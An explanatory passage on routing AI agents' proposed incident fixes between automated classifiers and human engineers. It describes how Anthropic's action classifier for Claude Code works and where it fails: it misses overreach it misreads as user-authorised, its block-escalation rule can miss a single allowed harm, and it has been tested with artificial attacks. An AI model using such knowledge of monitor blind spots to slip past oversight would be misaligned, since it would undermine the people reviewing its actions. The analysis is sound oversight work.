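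The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't argue for a bad action, and it removes the tool output mainly because it could contain malicious instructions. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse at spotting overreach. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

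When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. This escalation depends on repeated blocks, so it does not catch a single harmful action that the classifier wrongly allows.

If the same error rates applied to the example team's 400 monthly proposals, sending an engineer the cases on which the two stages disagree would hardly raise the share of faulty fixes above that in the original queue. The first stage would flag about 33 sound fixes and 7.5 faulty ones, and the second stage would then clear 32 of the sound ones and 0.8 of the faulty ones. About 2.5% of the cleared proposals would therefore be faulty. Replacing the second stage with an engineer would be better only if that engineer caught more than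 89% of the faults the first stage flagged.

These error rates probably wouldn't carry over to incident fixes, because the classifier mainly judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Someone who asks an agent to deal with high memory use on prod-api has arguably authorised a restart. The classifier doesn't receive the memory graph, so it can't detect that the restart would leave the leak in place. It could be useful against an agent that deletes too much, but much less useful against one that has misunderstood the incident.

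Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% in tests with artificial attacks by the AI safety company Apollo Research. The classifier should now never approve some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes production changes by hand still applies, and many fixes for serious incidents are such changes.

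### Why incidents are hard to learn from

DeCCaF learned about each simulated analyst from roughly 2,900 decisions, which would take an engineer in the example team three years to make at 80 a month. At the lower flagging rate, about one in nine flagged applications was fraudulent, so those decisions included around 330 frauds per analyst. An engineer who sees 1.6 faulty proposals a month would need 17 years to see that many.

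A team can collect examples of the agent's errors faster by breaking a test system on purpose. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes a benchmark that does this and uses system records, rather than a model's opinion, to measure the share of an agent's actions that reach beyond the affected services or violate a safety policy. These measurements could help estimate the agent's loss, but estimating the approver's loss would still require planted faults.

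The system that Saketos and colleagues describe learns the right answer to every question it escalates, but an operations team doesn't find out whether a denied fix would have worked. An algorithm that treated every denial as correct would learn to treat sound database changes as faulty if an engineer refused them. The team could try some denied fixes on a copy of its own system, although the copy may not reproduce the failure.

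Incidents also come in clusters, while Saketos and colleagues assume that each question arrives independently. One failed database can set off alerts in ten services, and an agent that misreads the failure may propose ten bad fixes for the same reason. The benefits of reviewing each fix would then no longer add up as they do in the table of six proposals, because reviewing one fix could expose the mistake behind all ten. The agent should probably escalate the shared diagnosis once before it asks about any single fix.

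People also differ greatly in what they let through. *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations* (2026) reports that three security analysts given the same queue of alerts escalated 62%, 17% and 24% of them. An engineer's skill may also vary between services, and between day and night. If the example team tried to measure each of its five engineers on four services, by day and by night, it would have 40 catch rates to estimate and only eight real faults a month, or one fault per combination every five months. DeCCaF fits one model to the whole team, which makes better use of so little data, but it still needs recorded faults to learn from.

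An algorithm that assigns cases by skill also makes that skill harder to measure. Alves and colleagues point out that if the best analyst always gets the hardest cases, that analyst's results will look worse than they should. They suggest regularly giving everyone some cases at random, to compare people fairly and see whether their performance has changed. An on-call team could do this with non-urgent proposals, though engineers would occasionally have to review a fix that the algorithm would have handled alone.
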